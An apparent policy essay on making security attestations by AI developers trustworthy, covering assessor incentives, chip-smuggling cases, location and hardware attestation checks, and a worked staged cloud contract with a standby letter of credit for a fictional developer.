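In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared certified websites with independent ratings of which sites sent spam or spread unwanted software. Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dubious sites gained much more from a seal than well-known shops did, and the standard was low enough for many dubious sites to meet.

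A compulsory attestation would avoid part of this problem, because good and bad developers would all need one. The skipped reviews are more worrying for a release condition, because a clerk who checks only a certificate's wording could not have detected them.

### What AI assessors have in common with Gujarat's

By late 2026 the assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI had much better access than most certifiers, and some could publish criticism of the company they examined. But they worked under few of the conditions that led Gujarat's auditors to report more truthfully.

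| Condition in the Gujarat experiment | AI assessors in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone else picks the auditor | The developer picks |
| A central pool pays a fixed fee | No pool exists; Accenture takes fees from Anthropic, while Transluce takes none from OpenAI |
| An independent team repeats a random sample of the work | Not a routine part of the arrangements |
| Accurate auditors earn more | No such scheme |
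| A regulator receives the report and can punish the plant | The readers are mostly the public and the developer's own board |

Paying assessors from a pool would be cheap. A 0.5% levy on the hypothetical rent of $6 million a day for 100,000 chips would raise $30,000 a day, or about $11 million a year. That would pay for around ten moderate-assurance audits at $1 million each. The public authority could collect the levy through the cloud operator's bill and pay whichever assessor it appointed.

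Random assignment works less well while so few assessors are competent. If only three firms can inspect the storage of model weights, a developer will get to know all of them, and each firm will expect to inspect that developer again. Picking one of the three at random would still stop the developer from choosing the most lenient firm or dropping one that refused to sign.

Repeat checks would have the best chance of catching a lie like the one in Norvane's certificate. If another team rechecked 4 of the 22 controls, chosen at random, it would have only an 18% chance of including control 9. But if the assessor invented one finding in each of ten certificates, and each certificate were rechecked this way, the chance that the rechecks would include at least one invented finding would be about 87%. An assessor that expected to stay in business would have to take that risk seriously, provided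 that the authority removed assessors from the list when it caught them lying.

The second team would have to come quickly, because a developer can switch a control on or off after the assessor leaves. A recheck a month later might clear a dishonest assessor or make an honest one look dishonest. Gujarat's engineers had a similar problem because a factory's emissions change from day to day, but these differences mostly averaged out across hundreds of plants. They would not average out across a handful of AI developers, so the second team would also need access logs and other records from the days of the original inspection.

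## What physical inspection and chip-level checks add

Physical inspection can reveal fraud that documents miss, but the goods inspectors see may also be fake. Trafigura learned that its nickel was rubble only when inspectors opened the containers. In a New York prosecution, however, the government alleges that the people who had smuggled a customer's AI servers to China set out thousands of fakes for the inspectors who came to check them.

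### Replicas in a warehouse

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the alleged scheme:

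1. A company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for itself.

2. The defendants and the company's executives prepared false records showing the company as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the orders internally.

3. Supermicro delivered the servers. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China, without the licence that US law required. At least $510 million of servers went this way between late April and mid-May 2025.

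4. The defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas where the company was supposedly storing its purchases. Supermicro's auditors came to inspect in August 2025.

5. Some of the same replicas were waiting when the Commerce Department made its own inspection. Sun and another broker had used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

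AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates the second staging to December 2025 and adds that, according to the indictment, Sun lied to the Commerce officer. The reuse of the replicas suggests the August audit had not exposed them.

Only Sun has been convicted so far, after pleading guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. Sentencing is set for September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and in June the trial was postponed to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang remains at large.

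Supermicro noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant. In August it said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Fortune (2026) reports that after an internal investigation, the company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct.

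### The Megaspeed charges

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors extended the case to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that US officials suspected of passing on Nvidia chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, alongside Liaw and Chang. Shao, who is a fugitive, allegedly used several companies as a front to hide that server orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

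Much less is established about Megaspeed, and no court has found that it diverted chips. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into the company in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Both departments confirmed this in November, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants and says that its business is lawful.

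Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which its newsroom produced with AI tools, reports that the server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, with Megaspeed as the real buyer. If so, the screening stopped the right customer, but an insider arranged for it to order under another name, which is a risk for any scheme that relies on screening customers.

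### Switching the server on

An inspector who compares serial-number stickers with a packing list is only checking one document against another, and anyone with a hair dryer can loosen a sticker and move it to different goods. Switching on one of the replicas, as an inspector would at the Italian factory, would have exposed it, because the replicas did not work.

An inspector doesn't have to test every server. If all the servers in a warehouse are fake, one test is enough. If the owner has smuggled out 50 of 1,000 servers and replaced them with replicas, an inspector who tests 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one replica. But the inspector has to be the one who chooses the 60, and should read each serial number from the running machine instead of the box.

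Real servers can also be moved after an inspection. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions a reported case involving 2,400 AI chips. The smuggler created a Malaysian shell company to buy the chips and placed them in a data center there so that inspectors would find them in the expected place. The chips later went to China. Switching on every server during the inspection would not have exposed the scheme, because the servers were genuine, working and in the right place that day.

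Inspecting at short notice makes it harder to stage replicas, but it won't reveal whether chips are removed the following week. That requires another visit or a remote check of the chips' location.

It also matters who sends the inspector, because a seller's audit is a weak safeguard when some of the seller's staff may profit from the sale. The alleged plot in New York was partly an effort by a Supermicro director to deceive the company's own compliance team. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, over illegal server exports to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The allegations in both cases are unproven.

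### Visits, video and signal delay

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has compared several checks that it thinks exporters or governments could introduce within about a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes three ways to locate chips.

| Check | What it can show | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | That real, working servers are present on the day, if the inspector tests them | High, because it takes a lot of labour | The owner can prepare for the visit or move the servers afterwards |
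| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Much the same, less firmly | Lower than a visit | The owner can stage the scene or use AI to generate the video |
| Signal delay | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known server, at almost any time | Low | It shows little about chips in transit or storage |

In a directed walkthrough, the auditor watches live video and tells someone on site where to go, which cabinet to open and which machine to restart. Unpredictable instructions make it hard to pass off an old recording as live. They are less effective against a real room filled with replicas, unless the auditor insists on seeing the machines run.

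Signal delay can limit how far a chip could be from a trusted server. The server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore after 6 milliseconds, the message took at most 3 milliseconds each way, and the chip is no more than about 600 km away by fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 900 km. The nearest part of China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China.

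The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip can be made to seem farther away but not closer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the method as harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. Telling Malaysia from China does not require street-level precision. But a reply that takes 25 milliseconds would not show which country the chip is in, because it could come from Hainan or from a Malaysian data center with a congested connection.

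IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated in 2024 that a software version of location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. If a site visit cost $20,000 (an invented figure), $1 million would pay for 50 visits.

However, the method might not have exposed the Supermicro scheme immediately. The Southeast Asian company was supposedly storing its servers, and a boxed server can't respond to messages wherever it is. The authorities would have needed a rule for unresponsive servers, for example that a buyer must install each server within 60 days or show it to an inspector. Such a rule would also be commercially reasonable, because a company that leaves $2.5 billion worth of servers in a warehouse loses money every day, which ought to prompt questions.

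Avellar suggests using the checks in layers. Signal-delay checks would run all the time, and an odd result would lead to a video walkthrough or a visit. This would save labour, which is scarce at the Bureau of Industry and Security. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar does not expect that to end the shortage, and thinks exporters or private auditors will have to do much of the work.

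The bureau has no system for accrediting such auditors. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates, with high uncertainty, that three full-time staff could start one in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. Auditors would compete to offer the most efficient service, which would keep prices down, and the bureau could penalise any that failed to carry out an approved plan. But if exporters chose and paid the auditors, the scheme would have the same weakness as the old system in Gujarat, so the bureau would need to repeat some of the inspections itself.

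### Location checks in Congress and at Nvidia

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location checks on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a version in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, an early step in making a law.

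The bill requires whatever technique is "feasible and appropriate" on the date it becomes law. Signal delay is a likely candidate. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100 chip existed by September 2026. Nvidia had confirmed that it was developing its own tool, which estimates a chip's location from its communication delay with servers that Nvidia runs. The manufacturer could deliver such a tool in a software update, so chips already in use would not need new parts.

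A tool from Nvidia has a practical advantage because Nvidia knows its chips best. But Nvidia also sells the chips and would be reporting on its own customers. A public authority should at least be able to run the test from its own servers and see the raw results.

Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia can pass every day while a company in Shenzhen rents it over the internet. The November 2026 export rule is meant to close this gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips.

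### A document signed by a chip

A location check also needs proof that the reply came from the right chip. Otherwise a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer for a server in China. Hardware attestation provides this proof, and it is the closest thing in computing to a trade document. A typical version works like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, a long number that should never leave the chip. The manufacturer also issues a certificate linking the matching public key to that chip.

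2. When the machine starts up, the hardware calculates a short digital fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing a single character of the software would change the fingerprint.

3. Whoever wants to check the chip, called the verifier, sends it a fresh random number.

4. The chip puts the random number and the fingerprints into a report and signs it with the secret key.

5. The verifier uses the manufacturer's certificate to check the signature, makes sure that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.

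The random number prevents the owner from sending in last month's report. If the verifier also times the reply, it learns something about the chip's location. The last step requires as little judgment as the clerk's work in Milan, and a computer can do it in a fraction of a second.

The signature check is also much stronger than the bank's. In *Gian Singh*, the bank could only judge whether a signature looked right, and a skilful forgery passed. A valid digital signature is practically impossible to produce without the secret key, but researchers have still shown ways to forge attestation reports.

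CNAS warned in 2024 that companies do not usually design these mechanisms to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. A smuggler is in that position, but a developer that rents chips generally is not, because the chips sit in the cloud operator's building. An attestation about rented chips is therefore harder for the developer to falsify, though the operator could still help falsify it.

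Much of the technology is already in use. According to CNAS, Google uses a similar system to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia have many of the necessary features. A release condition could rely on these features to verify some facts about Norvane's 40,000 chips, but not others.

| Question | What a signed report could show |
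|---|---|
| Are these the chips listed in the contract? | Yes, by checking each chip's identity |
| Are they in the agreed country? | Often, if the verifier also measures signal delay |
| Did they start with approved software? | Yes, for the software that the hardware fingerprints |
| How much computing have they done? | Possibly, with features that need further development |
| Does the two-person rule for copying weights work? | Only the part that the fingerprinted software enforces |
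| Did managers ignore a worrying test result? | No |

The fifth row covers control 9, which the assessor's employee lied about. If software on the backup servers enforced the two-person rule, a signed report could have given good evidence that the right version had loaded, whether or not anyone had entered the server room. But it would not show whether one employee knew a colleague's password and could give both approvals.

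Whether a developer is careful depends mostly on decisions that chip-level checks cannot detect. For example, a team may stop testing too early, or a manager may dismiss a dangerous result as a fluke. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats inspections of AI developers, with interviews, document audits and possibly code reviews, as a separate method from location tracking and reports by chips. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI do this kind of inspection, and better hardware would not replace them.

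Hardware reports could save assessors some time. An assessor who already knows which chips a developer is using and what software those chips started with can spend the visit talking to staff and reading decision records. The reports might also make it harder for a developer to understate its compute use, which is a weakness of the logs that Dean and Larsen propose, but they would cover only the chips that the assessor knows about.

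### Sold chips and rented chips

All these checks are more useful if someone can act on the result. A seller that discovers its servers are in Shenzhen can refuse the next order and report the customer, but it usually cannot get the servers back or turn them off. In late 2024, CNAS found no widely deployed way to stop an unauthorised person from using an AI chip after export.

Chip designers could build in limits on how buyers use chips after the sale. Under one proposal that CNAS describes, called offline licensing, a chip would need a licence to run and would use it up as it performed operations, much as a prepaid phone uses up credit. When the licence ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until the owner obtained another. A second proposal would limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer could use them for ordinary work but not combine them to train a frontier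 model.

Foreign buyers would have good reason to dislike a chip that needed American permission to keep working. A fault in the licensing system could also interrupt lawful users' computers, such as a hospital's. CNAS calls for more research before anyone uses such mechanisms for high stakes, and cites the Clipper chip, an American government design with a built-in back door that let officials read private data.

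A cloud operator doesn't need these checks because it keeps the machines. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for a 26-week training run, and in the fourth week an assessor discovers that thieves could easily copy the model. If the operator stops access at the end of that week, the developer loses the remaining 22 weeks, or about 85% of the planned compute. If the developer had bought the chips outright, neither the operator nor the authority could withhold any of that compute.

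The later in a run the authority cuts off access, the less compute it withholds. At the end of week 25, a cutoff would withhold only 4% of the compute, and the developer might already have a copy of a nearly finished model. The most demanding checks should therefore come early, and the authority should not rely on cutting off access later to make up for what it missed.

Stopping a model is also harder once it is in use. Pausing a training run sets the developer back, but cutting off a model that thousands of businesses depend on hurts them too. The operator could instead reduce capacity or block new customers while the developer fixes the problem. An operator with these options is more likely to act than one that can only cut the model off.

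### Checking for as long as the supply lasts

Payment under a letter of credit normally happens once, so one presentation of documents is enough. The Italian manufacturer loaded its goods in May and cannot change that shipment later.

The facts behind an attestation can change at any time while a developer is renting cloud compute. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that the developer lets an important control lapse. Over a six-month rental, the chance of at least one lapse is about 26%. A single certificate issued at the start would not detect a later lapse, whereas a check at the end of each month could find one about two weeks after it began, on average.

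The Institute for Security and Technology sees a similar change in export policy. In its view, the older rules blocked particular shipments, while controls on remote access involve managing how companies accumulate and use compute over time. Compliance then becomes a continuing task for the supplier.

Different checks suit different intervals, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audits in general. Checks of signed reports and signal delay could run every day because they need little labour, while engineers might retest security controls each month.

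Frequent checks also produce frequent false alarms. If the operator tests 40,000 chips a day and one test in 10,000 fails for a harmless reason, such as a bad cable, it will get about four false alarms a day. A contract that stopped all access after any failure would make the chips useless. It would be better to repeat the test, then ask the operator for an explanation, and send an inspector only if the explanation was poor. If 400 chips stopped responding on the same afternoon, an inspector should go to the site at once.

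Continuous checking is also more intrusive. A daily record of a developer's chips could reveal when it started a large training run, which would be valuable information for a competitor, and the cloud operator may be one. The authority could reduce this risk by receiving the detailed reports itself and telling the operator only whether the chips had passed.

In return, each certificate would give access to less compute. At the earlier hypothetical price, renting 40,000 chips for 180 days costs about $432 million, so a developer that could get all of that compute with one false certificate would have a strong motive to obtain one. If the developer needed a new certificate every 30 days, each would cover $72 million in compute, and a dishonest assessor would have to lie six times over the same period. If each lie had a 20% chance of being exposed, the chance that all six would go undetected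 would be about 26%.

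## A worked contract: staged cloud access backed by a standby credit

Suppose Norvane, the fictional developer, rents $2 billion of computing power to train and run its next model. Its contract includes a release condition at each stage, repeat inspections, a fraud clause and a bank's promise to pay a large sum if Norvane cheats. The figures are invented, except for the bank fees and those from real cases.

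### Four stages

The contract runs for 360 days. At the usual hypothetical price of $2.50 an hour, each chip costs $60 a day.

| Stage | Begins | Chips open | Rent for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1 | 40,000 | $216 million |
| 2 | Day 91 | 80,000 | $432 million |
| 3 | Day 181 | 110,000 | $594 million |
| 4 | Day 271 | 140,000 | $756 million |

Each stage requires a new attestation that all 22 listed security controls are operating. For stages 3 and 4, the assessor must also report the results of named tests on a checkpoint of the new model, which does not yet exist when the first chips become available.

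| Task | Who does it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Require the attestation and write its wording | The public authority, through the cloud operator's licence | Before the contract begins |
| Choose and pay the assessor | The authority, by lot from an approved list | 60 days before each stage |
| Inspect and sign | The assessor | Inspection ends no more than 30 days before presentation |
| Repeat 4 of the 22 checks | A second assessor, also chosen by the authority | Within a week of the first inspection |
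| Examine the certificate | The cloud operator | Five working days, with all objections in one notice |
| Waive a defect | The authority, in writing | Five working days after the notice |

The 0.5% levy on rent raises $10 million. The four attestations cost $1 million each, which leaves about $6 million for repeat checks, monthly retests and a tribunal.

Three events can interrupt access. The authority may suspend a stage for up to ten days under the fraud clause. If a monthly retest shows that a listed control is switched off, the operator closes access to the most recently opened chips until the control works again. If a new certificate is more than 30 days late, the operator starts closing access to the older chips too, because the last inspection is by then at least four months old.

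### A bank that hopes not to pay

An ordinary letter of credit would enforce this poorly. If Norvane's bank paid the rent whenever an attestation arrived, the operator would have one more reason to want the attestation accepted. The bank's role would also end when it paid, probably before anyone could discover a lie.

A standby credit fits better because the bank pays only after a reported failure. Flint notes that banks assume they will pay on an ordinary credit but generally not on a standby. Most standbys expire without a demand for payment, according to the ICC Academy.

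Here Norvane is the applicant, its bank is the issuer and the public authority is the beneficiary. The central clause might read:

> The Bank will pay the Authority $340 million on receiving the Authority's demand and an award signed and certified by the Tribunal named in Annex C. The award must state that a finding in a Certificate was false, and that the Developer knew it was false or was indifferent to whether it was true.

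The bank's clerk can check the documents without understanding AI models. Most of the relevant rules are in the International Standby Practices of 1998 (ISP98), which UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission, has reproduced. Under these rules, the bank must accept an award that appears to come from a tribunal and is suitably titled, signed, dated and certified. If the bank refuses, its refusal is in time within three business days and too late after seven.

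Under these rules, the beneficiary writes the required documents itself unless the standby says otherwise. If the clause asked for "a statement that a finding was false" without mentioning the tribunal, the authority could sign such a statement itself. As in an ordinary credit, a condition that names no document has no effect, so an extension "while a case is pending" would be useless unless the tribunal had to send the bank a notice of the case.

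The contract relies on a bank's standby credit because Norvane might be bankrupt by the time the tribunal decided whether it owed the $340 million. The bank must pay even if Norvane can't reimburse it. The bank could also fail, and Klein warns in *Standby Letter of Credit Rules and Practices Misunderstood or Little Understood* that the US agency winding up a failed bank may reject standbys on which no right to payment had yet arisen. Klein suggests letting the beneficiary demand a replacement from a stronger bank, for example within 30 days, and draw on the old credit if none arrives.

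Public bodies already use standbys in this way. Papillion, Nebraska, required a $250,000 letter of credit from a company that wanted a licence to run a keno club. When the club failed to keep enough money in reserve to pay winners, the city drew the full amount.

### Demands without a reason

Banks pay many standbys and similar guarantees on the beneficiary's word alone, which invites abuse. The best-known English example is the Court of Appeal's *Edward Owen Engineering Ltd v Barclays Bank International Ltd* (1978). An English company agreed to build greenhouses in Libya for £502,030. Its bank guaranteed a tenth of the price, £50,203, payable "on demand without proof or conditions". The Libyan customers never opened the confirmed letter of credit they had promised, so the company treated the contract as over. The customers demanded the guaranteed sum anyway. It looked very much as if they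 were in default, but the court found that fraud had not been established and refused to stop the payment.

Klein describes an even plainer case from Kuwait. An American supplier had delivered electrical equipment, the customer had accepted it, and the warranty had run out two years before the customer called the guarantee. The customer did not dispute that it had no valid reason for the call, but an American court refused an injunction, partly because the supplier could go to arbitration in Kuwait.

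A beneficiary can also profit without collecting anything. Klein reports that some foreign buyers refuse to release a guarantee until the supplier does extra work or accepts a lower price. In a variant, the "extend or pay" demand, the beneficiary threatens to take the money unless the applicant extends the credit.

Courts offer limited help against fraudulent demands. According to Reed Smith's *Restraining payment under letters of credits* (2020), the strict English test for fraud also applies to standbys, although a demand can count as fraud if the beneficiary does not honestly believe it is valid. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, many American companies feared fraudulent calls on their guarantees. Flint reports that courts mostly refused to intervene until Iranians took hostages at the US embassy, and then granted 12 of 14 requests. This suggests that politics influenced the judges.

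Some countries have a wider exception for unfair conduct, but it is also limited. In a case summarised by the ICC, a subcontractor on an undersea pipeline had provided a bond for S$956,395. It won a temporary injunction but later lost it because the other side's conduct was not unfair enough.

The United Nations (1996) convention on standby credits gives applicants more protection in the countries that have joined it. It lets a bank refuse a demand that clearly has "no conceivable basis", for instance because the applicant has undoubtedly done everything it owed. A court may block payment if strong evidence shows a high probability that the demand has no conceivable basis.

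Norvane's contract deals with the problem earlier, by requiring the tribunal's award before the authority can collect. The authority might still be mistaken or under political pressure, but Norvane will have had a hearing. An "extend or pay" threat would also fail without the award, because ISP98 treats it as an ordinary demand.

The ICC tried to make this kind of protection standard in its 1978 rules for guarantees, which required a court judgment or an arbitral award before payment. According to Goode, in *The New I.C.C. Uniform Rules for Demand Guarantees*, the rules never gained general acceptance, chiefly because of this condition. Buyers wanted guarantees as a substitute for a cash deposit, and they had the bargaining power to insist on quick payment. The ICC's later rules for demand guarantees leave the choice to the parties. According to the Turkish law firm Erdem & Erdem, the parties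 can still make payment depend on an arbitral award or a dispute board's decision.

That history is a weaker objection here than in trade. A buyer with a half-built factory needs money to hire another contractor, but the authority does not. The threat of losing $340 million can deter Norvane even if the tribunal takes two months to decide, and the authority can suspend access in the meantime on much less evidence.

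### How large the sum must be

Suppose that cheating on one attestation would let Norvane launch its model three weeks sooner, and that the head start is worth $50 million. There is a 20% chance that someone discovers the lie and proves it to the tribunal. A penalty of $100 million would cost Norvane only $20 million on average, so cheating would still pay. To deter it, the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it must exceed the gain:

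penalty > gain ÷ chance of being caught

At 20%, the penalty must exceed $250 million. At 50%, it need only exceed $100 million.

This assumes that Norvane keeps its head start even if it is caught. If the authority could take away the whole head start, a penalty above $200 million would be enough at a 20% chance of being caught, and one above $50 million at a 50% chance. But a launch is hard to reverse, so the higher figures are safer.

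Norvane has four chances to cheat, however, and the bank pays only once. Four false attestations would gain it $200 million. The chance that at least one is discovered is 59% (1 − 0.8⁴), so a $250 million credit would cost Norvane about $148 million on average, and cheating all four times would still be profitable. The credit must exceed about $339 million to deter this, so the clause sets it at $340 million.

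Published bank fees for standbys vary widely:

| Bank | Yearly fee | On $340 million |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Islam's *Fees and Charges*, performance standbys | 0.6–2.0% | $2.0–6.8 million |
| CIMB | 0.1% a month, or about 1.2% | $4.1 million |
| Standard Chartered's *SCBT Standard Trade Tariff* (2026) | 2.5% | $8.5 million |

These are standard tariffs from Malaysia and Thailand, and a large developer would negotiate its own price. The credit should remain open for a year after the last stage, since a lie may take time to discover. Over two years, it would cost between $4 million and $17 million, compared with $3 million to $12.5 million for a plain $250 million credit.

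A court might make the authority refund the money. In *Cargill International SA v Bangladesh Sugar & Food Industries Corporation* (1997), a buyer of sugar wanted to keep a $526,273 bond because the cargo had arrived late in a ship that was too old. The seller replied that the price of sugar had fallen, so the delay had cost the buyer nothing. The Court of Appeal held that, if the seller was in breach, the buyer could call the whole bond even without a loss, but could keep only enough to cover its actual loss.

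Clear words in the contract might change this result, but the trial judge thought that a term letting the buyer keep the money even if it had suffered no loss would be an unlawful penalty. The appeal judges left that question open. Klein explains that in the keno case, too, the independence of the credit did not protect the city from a claim that it had kept too much.

This is a serious difficulty for a deterrent. The public authority itself might lose nothing from a false attestation, and the $340 million is based on an estimate of Norvane's gain, not of anyone's loss. English judges have been more willing since 2015 to enforce a fixed sum that protects a legitimate interest, which would help. A safer design would have a statute set the penalty and the standby only guarantee its payment. Export law already allows civil fines of twice the value of a sale, so a penalty of 17% of the contract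 would not be unusually severe.

### How many wrong certificates get through

Even good assessors will make mistakes. Suppose 100 applicants seek an attestation, 90 comply with the standard, and assessors pass 98% of those that comply and 40% of those that don't.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90 that comply | 88.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 that do not | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 92.2 | 7.8 |

About 92 applicants pass, and about 4 of them should not have, so a certificate is right about 96% of the time. But 90% of the applicants complied in the first place. A regulator who reported only the 96% would leave out that the assessors missed four of the ten applicants who did not comply. Nearly a quarter of the refusals are also wrong.

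There are nowhere near 100 frontier developers, but 25 contracts with four stages each would produce as many applications.

If a wrong release leads to a stolen model that the developer can replace, four mistakes may be tolerable. If a single one could be catastrophic, the number to watch is the chance that any bad applicant gets through. With one assessor it is over 99%. The authority could require several assessors to agree:

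| Assessors who must all agree | Bad applicants that pass, on average | Chance that at least one passes | Compliant applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 83% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 48% | 5.3 |

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the assessors' errors are independent. Assessors who use the same tests will tend to miss the same problems. To bring the chance of any wrong release below 1%, they would have to pass only about one bad applicant in 1,000.

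No certificate is likely to achieve that. For a danger of this size, the authority should not rely on the attestation as the last barrier. It could open much smaller stages and have a government team test each checkpoint. It could also refuse a stage whenever the evidence was inconclusive, though it would then turn away honest developers more often. A larger standby would help less. It might deter some developers from cheating, but it would not stop one that wrongly believed its model was safe.

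### Three failures

**A late attestation.** Suppose the assessor needs eight more days to finish its work for stage 2. Norvane keeps the first 40,000 chips but must wait for the next 40,000, which postpones $19.2 million of rent. Norvane pays nothing for the delayed chips unless it caused the delay, for instance by keeping the assessor out of a server room, and the contract runs eight days longer to make up the time. Meanwhile, the operator may rent the delayed chips to other customers by the day. The bank isn't involved because the certificate is late, not false.

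**A forged attestation.** A Norvane manager learns that the checkpoint has failed a test and forges the certificate for stage 3. The assessor must send its own signed copy to the authority, so the forgery would normally fail within a day. But this manager has stolen the assessor's digital signing key and uses it to submit both copies. The operator's clerk finds no discrepancy, so the operator opens access to 30,000 more chips on day 181.

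On day 195 the assessor sees the certificate in the authority's records and says it never signed it. The authority suspends the stage that afternoon. By then Norvane has used $25.2 million of additional compute. The operator keeps the rent because it had no warning. The authority takes the case to the tribunal, which has 60 days to decide.

Norvane's directors say they knew nothing. The contract should settle this in advance by treating the knowledge of anyone who handles certificates for Norvane as the company's own. Once the tribunal issues its award, the bank pays $340 million and claims it back from Norvane. If a stranger had forged the certificate to embarrass Norvane, the authority would still suspend the stage, but the bank would pay nothing.

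**Lapse after a true attestation.** The certificate for stage 4 is accurate. Three weeks after access to the chips opens, an engineer switches off control 9, the two-person rule, to speed up a transfer of model weights and forgets to turn it back on. A monthly retest finds the problem nine days later.

The standby does not help here. No finding in the certificate was false when the assessor made it, so the tribunal has no false finding to declare. The operator closes Norvane's access to the newest 30,000 chips, and Norvane keeps paying $1.8 million a day for them until a retest succeeds. If that takes five days, the lapse costs Norvane $9 million.

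The contract is weakest here, because a developer that switches off an expensive control straight after each inspection risks far less than one that lies to the assessor. The authority could require Norvane to sign a monthly statement that every control has stayed on, and let a knowingly false statement trigger the standby as well. The engineer's honest mistake would still cost only the rent, but Norvane would risk the standby if it hid a deliberate lapse. The $340 million would need recalculating, though, because each statement would give Norvane another chance to cheat.

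### What an honest developer pays

If the operator passes on the levy, Norvane pays $10 million for it and $4 million to $17 million for the standby. The total is 0.7% to 1.4% of the contract, excluding the cost of Norvane's staff time.

Delay could cost Norvane much more. An honest developer with a 98% chance of passing each stage has about an 8% chance of at least one wrong refusal over four stages. If correcting a wrong refusal at stage 3 took three weeks, Norvane would get $37.8 million of compute late, and a rival might launch first. An appeal to a second assessor within five days would be worth more to Norvane than a lower levy.

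The burden is heavier on a small company. A newcomer with a $200 million contract, enough for about 9,000 chips for a year, would still pay about $4 million for four attestations. That is 2% of its contract, compared with 0.2% of Norvane's. Paying assessors from a common pool largely solves this, because the newcomer would pay a levy of only $1 million and levies on larger contracts would cover the rest.

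The standby is harder to make affordable. If the newcomer's possible gain from cheating is also a tenth of Norvane's, its credit would be $34 million. Norvane's bank may accept a fee alone, but a bank that doubts its customer wants cash. In *Greenland Bank Ltd v American Express Bank Ltd*, a Ugandan bank had to deposit $1.5 million and pay $15,000 a year to obtain a performance bond. The annual fee was 1% of the sum secured, so the deposit covered the whole bond. If the newcomer also had to deposit the full amount and its capital cost 15% a year, tying up $34 million for two years would cost $10.2 million, or 5% of its contract.

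More inspection would reduce that cost. If the second assessor repeated 11 of the 22 checks instead of 4, the chance that its sample included a single invented finding would rise from 18% to 50%. If this raised the chance of proving a lie from 20% to 50%, the newcomer's credit could fall from $34 million to about $21.5 million. The additional checks might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, while the smaller deposit would save the newcomer almost $4 million. Norvane would save proportionally less because it pays only a fee. The authority could offer every developer the same choice between a larger credit and more frequent checks. It could expect mainly smaller developers to choose the checks.
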